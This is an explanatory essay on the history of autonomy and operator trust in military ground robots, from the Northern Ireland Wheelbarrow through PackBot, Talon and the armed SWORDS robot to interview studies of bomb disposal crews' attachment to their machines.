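# Autonomy in Military Ground Robots, from Remote-Controlled Bomb Disposal to Self-Driving Vehicles, and What Operators Came to Trust

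## What remote control, autonomy, trust and automation bias mean

A military ground robot is a vehicle that moves on land with no one aboard. Armed forces usually call it an unmanned or uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV). Armies tried remote-controlled land vehicles in both world wars, but robots have been in regular service continuously only since 1972, starting with machines for handling bombs. The military trade of finding bombs and making them safe is called explosive ordnance disposal (EOD). The person who controls or supervises a robot is its operator. Operators of the early machines did all the seeing, steering and deciding from a distance. Engineers have since automated some of those tasks, mostly one at a time. By 2026 ground robots in Ukraine were hauling supplies, evacuating wounded soldiers and carrying machine guns.

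People can easily overstate how much control has passed from the operator to the machine. An army may forbid a task that its robot can do, and operators may leave a function off even though it works and the rules allow it.

Suppose an operator behind cover steers a tracked robot toward a suspected roadside bomb by watching video from its camera. The robot could be a PackBot, a 39-pound machine from the American company iRobot, with a 15-pound arm on top. Arnis Mangolds, a vice president at Foster-Miller, which made the rival Talon robot, described the limits of such a trip in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Makers of ground robots ask for better sensors and communication links* (2004). A typical run was 600 to 800 metres, and 800 metres was the limit of the radio's range. The video commonly arrived two to three seconds late. At five miles an hour, a robot travels between four and seven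 metres during that delay.

When a robot leaves radio range, digital video goes black without warning, whereas an analogue picture gets worse gradually, so the Talon carried both kinds of camera. A PackBot that lost contact in this way stopped. If the link did not come back, according to Route Fifty's *Giving military robots the brains to think for themselves* (2012), the operator had to track the robot down, possibly in the open. The patent *Method for automatic recovery of lost communications for unmanned ground robots* describes the operator moving until the radio works again, but that can also mean leaving cover.

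Some robots can instead drive back along the path they came by, which is called retro-traverse. Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, sits down and powers off by default when it loses its link, but its owner can set it to walk back. Boston Dynamics warns in its documentation for this function, *AutoReturn Service*, that walking back may make matters worse in some surroundings.

Besides getting the robot home, someone or something has to steer it, keep it upright on a kerb, close the gripper on a wire, recognise that a lump beside the road is an artillery shell and not a rock, and decide to fire the water cannon that knocks the trigger away from the charge. Software can take over any one of these tasks without the others. Some mistakes are much more serious than others. The team loses a robot if it tips over and can't right itself, but somebody may walk up to the shell if the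 software takes it for a rock.

### Who is driving

In 2003 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hosted a working group that tried to standardise the vocabulary, at first for a single Army programme. In NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework, Volume I*, remote control means that the operator steers continuously while watching the vehicle directly, as with a toy car. In teleoperation the operator also controls the robot continuously, but sees through its cameras or other sensors. Most people call both "remote-controlled".

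A semi-autonomous robot carries on by itself between the operator's commands. A fully autonomous one completes its mission without human intervention and adapts to conditions as it goes, but only "within a defined scope", as NIST puts it. A robot that patrols one fence without help therefore meets the definition, even though it may be useless anywhere else. In supervised operation, a person monitors the mission and steps in mainly to redirect it. NIST distinguishes this supervisor from the operator. A supervisor may watch several robots at once and assign an operator to help one that is in trouble.

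Most of the history of ground robots lies between teleoperation and full autonomy and consists largely of assist functions, which are single tasks that the robot carries out itself while the operator handles the rest. In *EOD Robot Operator Assist*, a project of Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC), the operator clicks on a target, and the robot plans a route and drives there. The operator can take over at any point on the way. The robot is semi-autonomous during the drive and teleoperated again once it arrives and the operator starts working the arm by hand. Its level of autonomy can change several times in one job, so a single label for the whole robot would be inaccurate.

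Engineers call this kind of handover trading control. They call it sharing control when person and computer work on the same task at the same time, as when the operator steers and the software brakes for obstacles. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device doing by itself something that a person used to do. Both arrangements fit this definition, which applies to a particular function, however clever the device is overall.

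### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale of automation comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. They studied underwater vehicles with cameras and arms, whose operators faced much the same problems as bomb technicians, including murky pictures and delayed signals. The scale's ten levels describe how a person and a computer can divide a decision. For choosing a route home, the levels are roughly as follows.

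| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the operator chooses the route and drives it |
| 2 | Shows all the possible routes |
| 3 | Shows a short list |
| 4 | Suggests one route |
| 5 | Drives that route if the operator approves |
| 6 | Drives it unless the operator objects within a set time |
| 7 | Drives it, then always informs the operator |
| 8 | Drives it and informs the operator only on request |
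| 9 | Drives it and informs the operator only if its program calls for a report |
| 10 | Chooses and acts with no regard to the operator |

Levels 2 to 6 of this scale all need a working channel to the operator, who has to see the options, approve one or object in time. When the radio link is lost, the robot can only wait, or act first and report later. Any human approval must therefore come before the mission, when somebody decides whether to switch on the return function. The operator can still allow or refuse the robot's action this way, but without having seen the situation in which it will act.

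In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A bomb disposal robot might sweep its thermal camera automatically and outline anything that resembles a wire, leave the decision to the operator, and then move its arm by itself to the point the operator has clicked. This robot has a lot of automation in gathering and acting, some in analysis and none in deciding.

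A single "level" for the whole robot hides these differences. If a robot drives home at level 7 but its water cannon is fired at level 1, the average is 4, which describes neither function. A buyer who hears only "level 7" will be correctly informed about the drive home but badly misled about the cannon. Surroundings matter too, because driving across a car park and driving through a collapsed house are different abilities, even if the same software does both. NIST therefore rates the difficulty of the mission, the difficulty of the environment and the robot's independence from people on separate axes. Sheridan himself later said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken the published levels.

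A numbered scale also suggests that robots move up it over time, but the Talon moved down. The original version had cruise control, satellite positioning, navigation between set points and obstacle avoidance. Foster-Miller's engineers gradually removed these functions to make the robot simpler, cheaper and more reliable. Mangolds told Military & Aerospace Electronics that everybody was talking about autonomy but that users "typically say they want more control". This is a manufacturer's impression, not a survey finding, and Mangolds also thought EOD trips were too short for autonomy to be worth having. Still, because the Talon lost functions it once had, a list of what engineers could build in 2004 would be a poor guide to what soldiers had.

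### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

When a robot has such a function, whether the operator uses it depends partly on trust. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See compared competing definitions of trust and chose to define it as an attitude. A person trusts an agent, human or machine, when they expect it to help them reach a goal although the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of actually leaving a task to the robot.

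Trust affects how much operators rely on a function but doesn't determine it. Lee and See point out that operators may trust a function but not use it because they lack the time to engage it or the effort outweighs the benefit. An operator with little trust in the automatic return may still use it if the alternative is walking toward a bomb. How often crews use a function is therefore weak evidence of how much they trust it. Questionnaires have a weakness too. Rezaei Khavas (2021) notes in *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that people report more trust in a robot in artificial situations than they show when the risk is real.

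Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See call excessive trust "overtrust" and insufficient trust "distrust." They also describe the specificity of trust, which matters a lot for ground robots. Highly specific trust applies to one function under present conditions. An operator with such trust might let the robot drive itself down a road, take over at the stairwell, and never consider letting it identify the bomb.

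In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley gave the resulting mistakes their usual names: misuse, which is relying on automation too heavily, and disuse, which is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

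According to Parasuraman and Riley, disuse often starts with false alarms, which occur because designers forget how rare the thing they want to detect is. In an invented example, one roadside object in a hundred is a bomb, and a detector catches 95% of bombs but also goes off at 10% of harmless objects. Among 10,000 objects, it will sound 95 times for bombs and 990 times for harmless objects. Only about one alarm in eleven is real, so ignoring the detector would be an understandable mistake for crews to make.

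The same paper uses a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate whatever they can and leave the remaining tasks to people without asking whether people do them well. This is an ongoing risk with ground robots because they acquired their functions piecemeal.

Two further terms describe overreliance by operators. Complacency means checking an automated function less often than its failure rate warrants. Seldom checking a function that almost never fails is not a fault in itself, since attention is limited and the operator needs most of it for the bomb. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of examining the evidence oneself, and it produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the machine fails to report something and the person misses it too. For example, the software doesn't flag a tripwire, and the operator drives into it although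 it was visible on the screen. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice, such as when the software proposes a path across a ditch and the operator approves it with the ditch in plain view.

Attachment to a robot is different from trust in it. Brookings' *Robots at War* describes a bomb disposal team near Baghdad whose commander, a Navy chief petty officer, wrote home about an explosion that had destroyed the unit's most fearless member, a robot. Crews also show this kind of affection by naming a robot or caring for it. They feel it for a particular machine, and it requires no expectation about what that machine will do unaided, so a team can mourn a robot that moved only on command.

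Researchers sometimes blur two kinds of trust that Rezaei Khavas distinguishes. Performance-based trust is the belief that a robot is capable and reliable, while relation-based trust is acceptance of the robot as a social partner. Only performance-based trust bears directly on whether to let the robot drive itself home, and grief over a lost robot is not evidence of that kind of trust.

### What calibration is worth

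This example, again with invented numbers, shows how much calibrated trust can improve results. A robot has finished its job, and its radio link is working. The operator can drive it back by hand or press a button for automatic return. Half the runs are on open road and half are in rubble. Driving by hand succeeds in 85% of runs on either terrain, while automatic return succeeds in 95% of runs on open road and 60% in rubble.

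| Operator's habit | Open road | Rubble | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always automatic | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Always manual | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Automatic on road, manual in rubble | 95% | 85% | 90% |

An operator who knows only the overall figure of 77.5% will sensibly refuse the automatic return and get the robot back in 85% of runs. That operator's trust is accurate but not specific enough. An operator who also knows where the function works will get back five more robots in every hundred runs, without any improvement to the robot.

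The gain depends on reading the ground correctly. Driving by hand on the road lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points, while pressing the button in rubble lowers it by 25. If the operator misreads a fraction *e* of the runs on each kind of ground, overall success is 90 − 17.5*e* percent, which falls to 85% when *e* reaches about 29%. An operator who errs more often than that would do better always driving by hand. Because the error in rubble is much worse, an operator unsure of the ground has good reason to keep driving by hand.

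All of this assumes a working radio. If the link drops, the operator can no longer drive the robot by hand, and unless it returns automatically, it will stay where it is and someone may have to fetch it. A 60% chance of getting it back through the rubble may then be well worth taking, if a failed attempt won't leave the robot somewhere worse.

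## Remote-controlled robots for bombs and guns, 1972 to 2008

### The Wheelbarrow in Northern Ireland

At the beginning of 1972, British soldiers in Northern Ireland were still taking bombs apart by hand. A retired bomb disposal officer who had served there described the work in a letter that the MP Nick Hawkins read to the House of Commons (Hansard, 1998). Disposal teams dealt with 4,295 incidents in 1972. Early that year they received a new weapon called Pigstick, which used a small explosive charge to drive a jet of water through a bomb's circuits. It worked well however complicated the fuse was, but somebody had to carry it to the bomb because the muzzle had to be within three inches.

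The bombers took advantage of that walk by setting timers to run out at about the moment the disposal officer would arrive. They also turned to car bombs, against which Pigstick was almost useless. The army responded to the timers with long "soak times", during which nobody went near the device. This protected the operators, but nearly all the hand-delivered bombs then exploded, and hoaxes caused huge disruption.

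Nobody had a good way of disabling a car bomb, but moving one helped a great deal because blast weakens quickly with distance. The letter's author estimated that moving a bomb ten metres could mean broken windows instead of major structural damage. Attaching the tow rope was the difficult part, so Lieutenant-Colonel Miller, who ran gunnery trials at an army vehicle establishment, built a machine to do it. According to the RAF Museum's *Remotec Wheelbarrow Mk.7*, the design started from an electric three-wheeled garden wheelbarrow, and the machine kept the name when tracks replaced the wheels.

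*Goliath*, a post on the bomb disposal history blog Standing Well Back, casts some doubt on the usual account of the Wheelbarrow as the idea of a few ingenious people. The Mark 4 of early 1973 had tracks shaped like those of the Goliath, a remote-controlled demolition vehicle that the German army used in the Second World War, and a press cutting from 1973 even calls the British machine "Goliath". The post leaves open whether the similarity was copying or coincidence.

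At first the operator drove the Wheelbarrow up to a suspect car and used it to attach the rope. Miller then added attachments for carrying weapons, so the operator could place one against the car and back the robot away before firing. Later he made it able to carry Pigstick too. A team could now attack a hand-delivered bomb within minutes of arriving. Previously it would have waited, and the bomb would probably have gone off. The operator no longer had to walk up to the bomb, but still steered the robot and made all the decisions.

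Bombs killed eight disposal operators between January 1971 and August 1972. The Wheelbarrow came into use in late August, and three operators died between then and the end of 1973, so the rate fell from 0.40 deaths a month to 0.19. The numbers are small enough that the fall could be due to chance. At the earlier rate, 6.4 deaths would be expected in the later 16 months, but three or fewer would still occur about one time in eight. Pigstick and the soak times also date from around this period. The letter's author, who lost friends to bombs before the robot existed, admitted that nobody could credit the whole improvement to the Wheelbarrow.

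The same letter is the source of the often-repeated figure that bombs destroyed more than 400 Wheelbarrows between 1972 and 1978, including machines Britain had exported. The author assumed that many of these losses had saved an operator's life, which probably overstates the number of lives saved. Many of the robots were probably lost in places where nobody would have walked, because a team with a robot had a reason to send it in while the timer was still running, when a team without one could often wait. Standing Well Back also notes that early Wheelbarrows delivered explosive charges as often as disabling tools, which made damage to the robots more likely.

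The army kept upgrading the Wheelbarrow for more than four decades. The Ministry of Defence's *British Army receives pioneering bomb disposal robots* records that the army received the first four of 56 replacements, the American-made T7, in December 2018 under a £55 million contract. The British Army's *Engineering Equipment* lists the Wheelbarrow's planned retirement as 2020. Another robot, Cutlass, had already taken over its work inside the United Kingdom. Lieutenant-Colonel Andy Stevens of the UK Defence Academy told a London conference that crews in Iraq and Afghanistan were still using robots on the same fundamental concept as in 1972. Shephard Media (2011) quoted one of the principles he gave, "always put a robot into harm's way".

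### From 22 robots to 5,000

American forces first used the Talon abroad in 2000, in Bosnia, to move and dispose of live grenades, according to Defense Industry Daily's *RadioShack Replaced*. The PackBot grew out of a 1998 project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It had reached Afghanistan by 2002, according to *How many robots does it take?* (Aylward, 2018). That early version had only a camera and an extendable arm on a tracked base, which was enough for operators to look around corners and into caves.

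These deployments were small until insurgents in Iraq began burying bombs beside roads. By 2005 such attacks had nearly doubled in a year, to 29 a day, and The Honolulu Advertiser reported that the number of disposal specialists had not kept up. One National Guard sergeant described waiting 24 hours at a site for a disposal team. In 2004 the Army took the entire first production run of a bomb disposal robot that American police forces were about to test, and TechBeat (2004) reported that the tests would start late.

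The Robotic Systems Joint Project Office, which procured robots for the Pentagon, showed the growth year by year in its *NDIA Briefing* (2007), a set of slides for an industry audience.

| Year | Robots | What the office noted |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 22 | Afghanistan only: 12 PackBots, 6 of a model called MATILDA and 4 small mine flails, with no repair support |
| 2004 | 162 | Mainly bomb disposal; five suppliers, because no single one could build 162 |
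| 2005 | 1,800 | Work spreads to mine clearance and security |
| 2006 | 4,000 | Engineers and infantry use them, including to clear routes |
| 2007 | 5,000 | Armed robots on the battlefield; special forces assess uses |

Other published counts differ, mostly because they measure different things. Military & Aerospace Electronics gave 163 robots for Iraq in 2004, apparently the same order plus one machine. The military communications association AFCEA described the 162 as an initially classified request for both wars, and the 5,000 as robots in the theatre, where they outnumbered American armoured fighting vehicles.

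Larger totals usually add up purchases or shipments over several years. In April 2007, StrategyPage's *Procurement* (2007) reported that more than 6,000 robots had been shipped to the combat zone over six years. Destroyed robots explain only a little of the gap between this and the Pentagon's 5,000, since the office counted just 150 losses in Iraq in 2006. Robots that had been sent home, or that units had bought outside the office's programmes, may explain the rest. Aylward's article gives a figure of 7,000 alongside the year 2007, but the Army project manager it quotes was counting every robot the Army had bought in more than a decade, not just those in use in 2007.

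Figures for the Talon alone agree fairly well. StrategyPage reported that the military bought 1,000 between 2000 and April 2007 and had another 200 on order. The manufacturer's announcement, in SecurityInfoWatch's *2,000th TALON Military Robot Deployed*, gave 1,000 deliveries from 2001 to 2007 and a total of 2,000 thirteen months later.

Prices varied with the model and what came with it. In March 2005 the US Navy ordered 150 PackBots for $18.4 million, or about $123,000 each (Crane, 2005, *More iRobot Packbot Robotic Infantry Soldiers Headed to Afghanistan and Iraq*). Two years later the Army paid $173,000 each for 151 Talons. The BomBot, which its supporters called a high-tech toy truck with a dump bed for dropping a charge, was much cheaper. A contract for 309 of them, reported in Defense Industry Daily's *Radio Shack v2.0*, works out to about $32,000 each. Around 2009, PBS correspondent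 Tom Bearden reported that the robots bought since 2003 had cost an average of $100,000 to $200,000.

According to the Pentagon office's slides, robots went on 30,000 missions in Iraq in 2006, and teams found and cleared 11,100 bombs. The 150 destroyed robots amount to one for every 200 missions. If all of them had been Talons at the 2007 price, replacing them would have cost about $26 million, or some $2,300 for each bomb cleared. That excludes repairs, which numbered 16,000 a year, more than one for every two missions. Losses were uneven. Steve Roberson, a former Marine whom Bearden interviewed, lost five Talons in seven months in western Iraq. Asked whether five soldiers would otherwise have died, Roberson, who by then worked for the manufacturer, said only that it was "a possibility".

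The 30,000 missions are weak evidence of trust because, according to the same slides, the standard procedure was to send a robot first and have a person put on a bomb suit only where the terrain stopped the robot.

### What the operator did

*Robots Take the Heat* (Lawlor, 2005) describes the equipment, based on interviews with the Marines who managed the American robots and their repair. A disposal team had two robots, one of them a spare, and a laptop-sized control station that travelled in a briefcase. The screen showed video from the robot's cameras and the state of its mechanisms. One team member usually controlled the robot for the whole mission, with a joystick, knobs or a computer panel depending on the model. A good operator could use the robot's claw to undo latches and open car doors, and some robots could untie bootlaces. Master Sergeant Ted Bogosh, who managed the repair facility,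 said that many earlier robots had no claw and could only go up and look or, in some cases, drop off a package.

Working a robot's arm through a camera is harder than driving the robot. The bomb disposal PackBot had a three-link arm that could reach two metres. If each joint has its own control, moving the gripper in a straight line takes several commands, and their order matters. In a simplified arm with two one-metre links, suppose the gripper starts level with the shoulder joint and one metre in front of it. To push the gripper half a metre straight ahead, the operator must lower the shoulder by about 19 degrees and open the elbow by about 37. Moving the shoulder first makes the gripper dip 32 centimetres on the way, which would be a serious mistake if the bomb were directly underneath. If the elbow moves first, the gripper rises 48 centimetres before coming down again.

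The operator had to judge all this from a flat, often delayed picture. In 2007 the Pentagon's robot office still listed depth perception and radio interference among the challenges ahead.

The robot's range mattered for survival because it determined how far from a bomb the team could stand. Bogosh would say only that a team could work from "football fields away". A PackBot with an explosives sensor could go about 1,000 feet (300 metres) from its control unit, according to Aylward. Foster-Miller published ranges of 800 to about 1,200 metres for the Talon. Insurgents watched how far from a bomb the teams parked and, Bogosh said, began planting a second bomb at that distance. A team with a short-range robot had fewer places to park.

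In Scientific American's interview *Are Military Bots the Best Way to Clear Improvised Explosive Devices?*, Joseph Dyer, iRobot's chief operating officer, explained that crews were still going out in 2010 to fetch robots that had lost their radio link. He said this was "not a popular thing", since anyone who wanted to be out there would not have sent a robot. Rough ground could also force a person to go. Going out in person had become a fallback, but operators still had to be ready to do it.

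Stew Magnuson's *Fearless warriors* (2006) reported on a conference where five specialists back from Iraq told manufacturers what they thought of the robots. Bryan Bymer's Navy team had answered 500 calls between April and October 2005 and made 328 bombs safe, using a Talon and a PackBot. Bymer had no doubt that the robots saved lives. The complaints were about speed and terrain. Army Staff Sergeant Robert Shallbetter liked the Talon because it was ready as soon as the team arrived, whereas the PackBot took 90 to 120 seconds to start, a long wait for people sitting in a known position among insurgents. A third robot, the Vanguard, worked well on smooth surfaces but handled Iraqi terrain badly. Insurgents also put rocks and lumps of concrete around their bombs to slow the robots down.

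A manufacturer could meet these demands with faster electronics and better tracks, while leaving the operator to do all the driving.

### "Full autonomy" in the brochure

By then, iRobot was already advertising support for autonomy. Crane's article of March 2005 quotes the company's brochure for the PackBot Scout, the reconnaissance model, which promised a software architecture that supported modes from basic teleoperation "through full autonomy". This meant that engineers could write software for autonomous driving and run it on the robot. It doesn't show that the Army had bought such software or that any crew had used it.

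Crews had much more modest machines. The first production lots of the Navy's versions of the PackBot and the Talon arrived in December 2005. Each system consisted of what Marine Link called "a teleoperated vehicle with a manipulator", a control station and a circuit for firing disposal tools. Bogosh told Lawlor that some robots could perform some actions autonomously but that all of them needed an operator. He wouldn't say how autonomous they were, because the insurgents might read the article. The brochure for the bomb disposal PackBot does mention one real assist function, which automatically moved the camera to a good viewing angle once the robot was near its target.

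Dyer's 2010 interview is the best check on the brochure, since it comes from the same company five years later. Soldiers were then driving the robots with a joystick, "much like a video game", with one operator for each robot. Dyer described autonomy as the next phase, "just beginning", with cruise control and driving back to the last place with a radio signal as examples. Dating autonomy in military robots from the sales literature would therefore place it at least five years too early.

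### SWORDS: the same robot with a gun

The Army's first attempt to use armed ground robots in Iraq began with the Talon, a bomb disposal robot. Robert Quinn, who ran the Talon business at Foster-Miller and so had robots to sell, said that soldiers loved the Talon and had asked for weapons on it. Adding them took Foster-Miller and the Army's Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey only six months and about $2 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*, published in January 2005. They called the armed version SWORDS, for Special Weapons Observation Reconnaissance Detection System. Colucci's *Explosive ordnance disposal robots outfitted with weapons* notes that all four American armed services had already authorised the Talon for bomb disposal by the time of an early live demonstration.

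SWORDS carried a standard machine gun, either the M249 with about 350 rounds or the heavier M240 with about 300. It had four cameras, moved at about four miles an hour and cost $200,000. The operator controlled it from up to half a mile away, using a 30-pound unit with two joysticks, a few buttons and a video screen. The link could be radio or optical fibre, according to *Weaponized Talon*, a brochure from the maker, Foster-Miller. SWORDS was no more autonomous than the bomb-disposal robot that crews already used. Its gun fired only when the operator had identified a target on the screen and pressed a button.

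The Army planned to send 18 of the armed robots to Iraq in March or April 2005. *Army's Veteran Bomb-Disposal Robot Now 'Packs Heat'* (Gilmore, 2006) describes the Army still exhibiting one at the Washington Auto Show in January 2006. Only three went to Iraq, in the summer of 2007. *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, a second article by Magnuson that relies mainly on Quinn, reports that senior Army leaders were uneasy about the safety of sending the robots on combat missions, so they had them placed in fixed positions behind sandbags. Quinn objected that a mobile weapon that isn't allowed to move might as well be "on a tripod". As of April 2008, the three robots had not fired a shot at an enemy.

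That month, at a robotics conference in Pittsburgh, an audience member asked Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground combat systems, about SWORDS. Fahey answered that "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move". Popular Mechanics reported that the Army had pulled the robots off the battlefield almost immediately. Others embellished the story. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* said the robot had "apparently attempted" to aim its machine gun at American soldiers. The article was partly a joke, but it was presented as an account of Fahey's remarks, and he had not described anything like that. Magnuson reported Fahey as saying that the turret had moved without a command and the gun had never fired by itself, but that "everybody lost confidence in it".

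Popular Mechanics then published a clarification, which *Is it really an issue of "being taken out of context?"* (opswarfare, 2008) reproduces beside the original paragraph. The magazine said Fahey had given no timeline, so the movement could have happened before or after the robots reached Iraq, and conceded that "yanked" and "pulled off the battlefield" had misled people. Fahey wrote in an email to a Wired blog that SWORDS was "still deployed".

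Foster-Miller's version is in Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe*. Cynthia Black, a company spokesperson, called the story an urban legend and said there had been just three uncommanded movements:

- A loose wire caused one.
- A broken solder joint caused another.
- In the third, a motor burnt out and the robot slid backwards down a hill.

The engineers responded to the first two incidents with double soldering and redundant circuits. According to the company, all three incidents happened before the robot was deployed and before it passed its safety certification, which the technology site Engadget dates to 2006.

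The two versions don't quite match. Fahey described a gun or turret moving, but in the slide down the hill the whole vehicle moved. Gizmodo's summary doesn't make clear what moved in the incidents involving the wire and the solder joint, so Fahey may have meant one of those, or a fourth incident. Foster-Miller had a commercial reason to play the matter down, but it is the only party that dated any incident, and none of these accounts places an uncommanded movement in Iraq. The robots were still deployed, but behind sandbags. Most likely, the known faults occurred in testing, the engineers repaired what they could, and the Army's leaders still didn't want the robots moving about among soldiers.

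Their caution is easier to understand if one compares an armed Talon with a bomb disposal one. A bomb disposal Talon that lurches may set off the bomb, but the crew is behind cover and expects to lose a robot now and then. If an armed one lurches, its gun may end up pointing at people on its own side. A fault rate that is acceptable for bomb disposal may therefore be unacceptable for an armed robot, even though the chassis and the remote control are the same. Parking the robot prevented another slide down a hill, but its gun could still turn.

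Without the disposal robot, somebody had to walk up to the bomb, whereas the alternative to an armed robot was to use soldiers with machine guns, and the Army already had plenty of them. Fahey also told the conference that one really bad accident might keep the Army from fielding an armed robot for 10 to 20 years.

The Army trusted the same chassis to handle bombs but not to carry a gun on patrol. Senior leaders made the decision about the gun, so it shouldn't be counted as evidence that operators distrusted the robot. Fahey said that "everybody" had lost confidence, but it isn't clear that this included the soldiers at the controls. Some soldiers were willing to arm robots. At least one American unit in Iraq attached Claymore anti-personnel mines to its small camera robots and sent them ahead where it suspected an ambush.

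SWORDS then stalled. Quinn called this a chicken-and-egg problem, because the Army had no tactics for armed ground robots and couldn't develop any until it had enough robots to train with. The Army had authorised the purchase of 80 more, but its acquisition office never requested the money. With three robots behind sandbags, the operators had little chance to learn what SWORDS did reliably and what it didn't, and they needed that experience to judge how far to trust it.

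## How bomb disposal crews felt about their robots

### Names, medals and Scooby Doo

Unlike the SWORDS operators, bomb disposal crews had long practice with their robots, and reporters noticed that some crew members had become fond of them. Joel Garreau wrote about this in The Washington Post in 2007. According to the magazine Strange Horizons' retelling of his article, troops had nominated several bomb-clearing robots for medals, and the 737th Ordnance Company had promoted its Talon to staff sergeant. A personal blog, Bayou Renaissance Man (2012), also mentions Purple Hearts, funerals and fishing trips.

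Soldiers under strain joke about most things, so mock promotions may not show that crews felt attached to their robots. The US Army also encouraged this way of talking. Carpenter (2013), in *The Quiet Professional*, quotes a 2010 Army recruitment video in which a sergeant named Dean points to a Talon and calls it the "fourth member" of the three-man team. A colleague adds that they call the robot "mini-Dean" because Dean drives it. The lines may have been scripted, but recruits who watched the video would have been introduced to the idea of a robot teammate before they ever handled a robot.

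The most famous of the named robots was a PackBot called Scooby Doo, whose remains iRobot displayed at the National Press Club in Washington. According to eWeek's *iRobot Takes Military Bots for a Test Drive* (2012), Scooby Doo's 19th mission in Iraq was its last. Someone had written a tally of its successes on an internal part: 17 improvised bombs, one car bomb and one piece of unexploded ordnance. That makes 19, so either the crew counted the final mission as a success or the robot had dealt with two devices on an earlier mission. Other accounts give 18 missions, possibly the number it survived, or 35, which is harder to explain.

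Accounts also differ on what happened to the wreck. In eWeek's version, the owner shipped the pieces back to the United States, hoping for a repair. In the blogger's version, a visibly upset soldier carried the remains into the repair depot at Camp Victory in Iraq and turned down a brand new robot because he wanted Scooby Doo back. Both could be true, one after the other. The wreck and the tally are good evidence that the robot existed and that its crew kept score. The soldier's refusal makes this a story about love, but that detail has passed through an unknown number of retellings. Much of the story reached the public through iRobot executives, who had good reason to publicize a robot that took the blast instead of its crew.

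P. W. Singer's book *Wired for War* (2009) brought Scooby Doo to a wider audience, with a photo caption that calls it one of the very first robots "killed". The Navy chief's letter about his unit's fearless robot also reached readers through Singer's book, since the Brookings article that describes the letter is an extract. When a few stories are repeated often, readers can easily mistake them for many separate cases.

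People can also feel sorry for a robot they have never worked with. Hoijtink and Tröstl, in *The Intimacies of Soldier-Robot Relations and the Making of Remote Warfare*, describe a test in the Arizona desert, where soldiers watched a five-foot mine-clearing robot modelled on a stick insect. Each time the robot found a mine and blew it up, it lost a leg and carried on, until it was dragging itself along on its last one. The essay contrasts such sympathy with the dehumanisation of the people who live where armies fight by remote control. The soldiers watching the test didn't depend on the robot, so what they felt can't have been trust in it.

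### Twenty-three interviews

Julie Carpenter, then a doctoral student in education at the University of Washington, found no published research on soldiers and robots that started from the soldiers' own accounts, so she collected accounts herself. From March to August 2011, she advertised for participants on Facebook and LinkedIn, emailed ordnance companies, and left fliers in veterans' hospitals and in coffee shops near military bases. She offered $35 to participants, who had to have trained and worked with robots in a military field setting. People whose only experience was with drones or fully autonomous machines didn't qualify.

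Carpenter's advertisements didn't mention bomb disposal, but all 23 people she recruited came from that trade, because her first contact belonged to a local bomb disposal community and word of mouth worked better than fliers. Twenty-two were men. The group's average age was 34, with an average of 13 years of service. Fifteen were in the Army, five in the Air Force, two in the Navy and one in the Marine Corps.

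Carpenter met nine of them in coffee shops and spoke to the other 14 over Skype. Each session began with a questionnaire, followed by an interview of about 40 minutes in which she asked 12 prepared questions and followed up when an answer seemed worth pursuing. She asked for a definition of "robot" in the questionnaire and again at the end, so that people could revise their answer.

Carpenter and a fellow doctoral student read every transcript separately and gave each answer one or more codes from a list of 38, which drew on earlier research about people and robots in teams. They compared notes, revised the codes and went through the material again. Carpenter then wrote possible themes on cards and sorted them into groups. Two serving bomb disposal technicians checked the findings.

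A study like this can show what sorts of things crews say, but it doesn't reliably show how common each one is. Carpenter mostly reports patterns, with words like "several" and "many", and warns that the results may not hold for bomb disposal personnel in general. The sample was too small to compare the services, and some volunteers deployed before she could interview them. She also couldn't watch crews at work, so everything about their behaviour depends on what they remembered and were willing to tell her. Some of the advertisements described the study as about "human-robot teamwork", which could have encouraged people to talk about robots as teammates.

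### A tool with a name

If participants were nudged, it didn't affect how they defined a robot. In the questionnaire, every participant described a robot as a tool, a device, a machine or something mechanical, and their answers at the end of the interview were similar.

Participants talked about their human colleagues quite differently. Simon, a Marine master gunnery sergeant (all the names are pseudonyms), said that anyone wearing a bomb disposal patch was family. Participants valued one another's ability to argue over a plan, notice what somebody else had missed and learn from it afterwards. They seldom mentioned any of this when talking about robots.

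Many operators didn't treat the robot quite like an ordinary tool, however. Carpenter calls this the Robot Accommodation Dilemma. Operators regard the robot as a critical tool whose abilities and limits they must know thoroughly. They also define it as mechanical but are still working out how to behave toward it, so they treat it at various times as a pet, a person or a part of themselves. "Dilemma" may be too strong, since nobody she quotes seems to have agonised over it. Participants generally knew they were being playful when they gave a robot human traits. Although they sometimes spoke to robots as if to people, they didn't judge a robot's capabilities as they would a person's.

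Brady, a 28-year-old Army sergeant, named his team's Talon robot Elly. He coaxed it with "C'mon honey" while using it to pull a bomb apart, and the team washed it after missions. Toward the end of their tour, Connor's crew slept in their truck five or six nights a week, with their Talon in the aisle. The youngest member called it Danielle, Connor said, "so he'd have a woman to cuddle with at night". After a bomb destroyed Danielle, the crew named later robots after film stars and musicians, choosing the names by vote.

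Whether crews named their robots seems to have depended more on the people than on the machine. Jed, a Navy senior chief petty officer, had served with a younger team that named some of its robots and an older team that never discussed it. On his teams, married men treated their robots as male and single men treated theirs as female.

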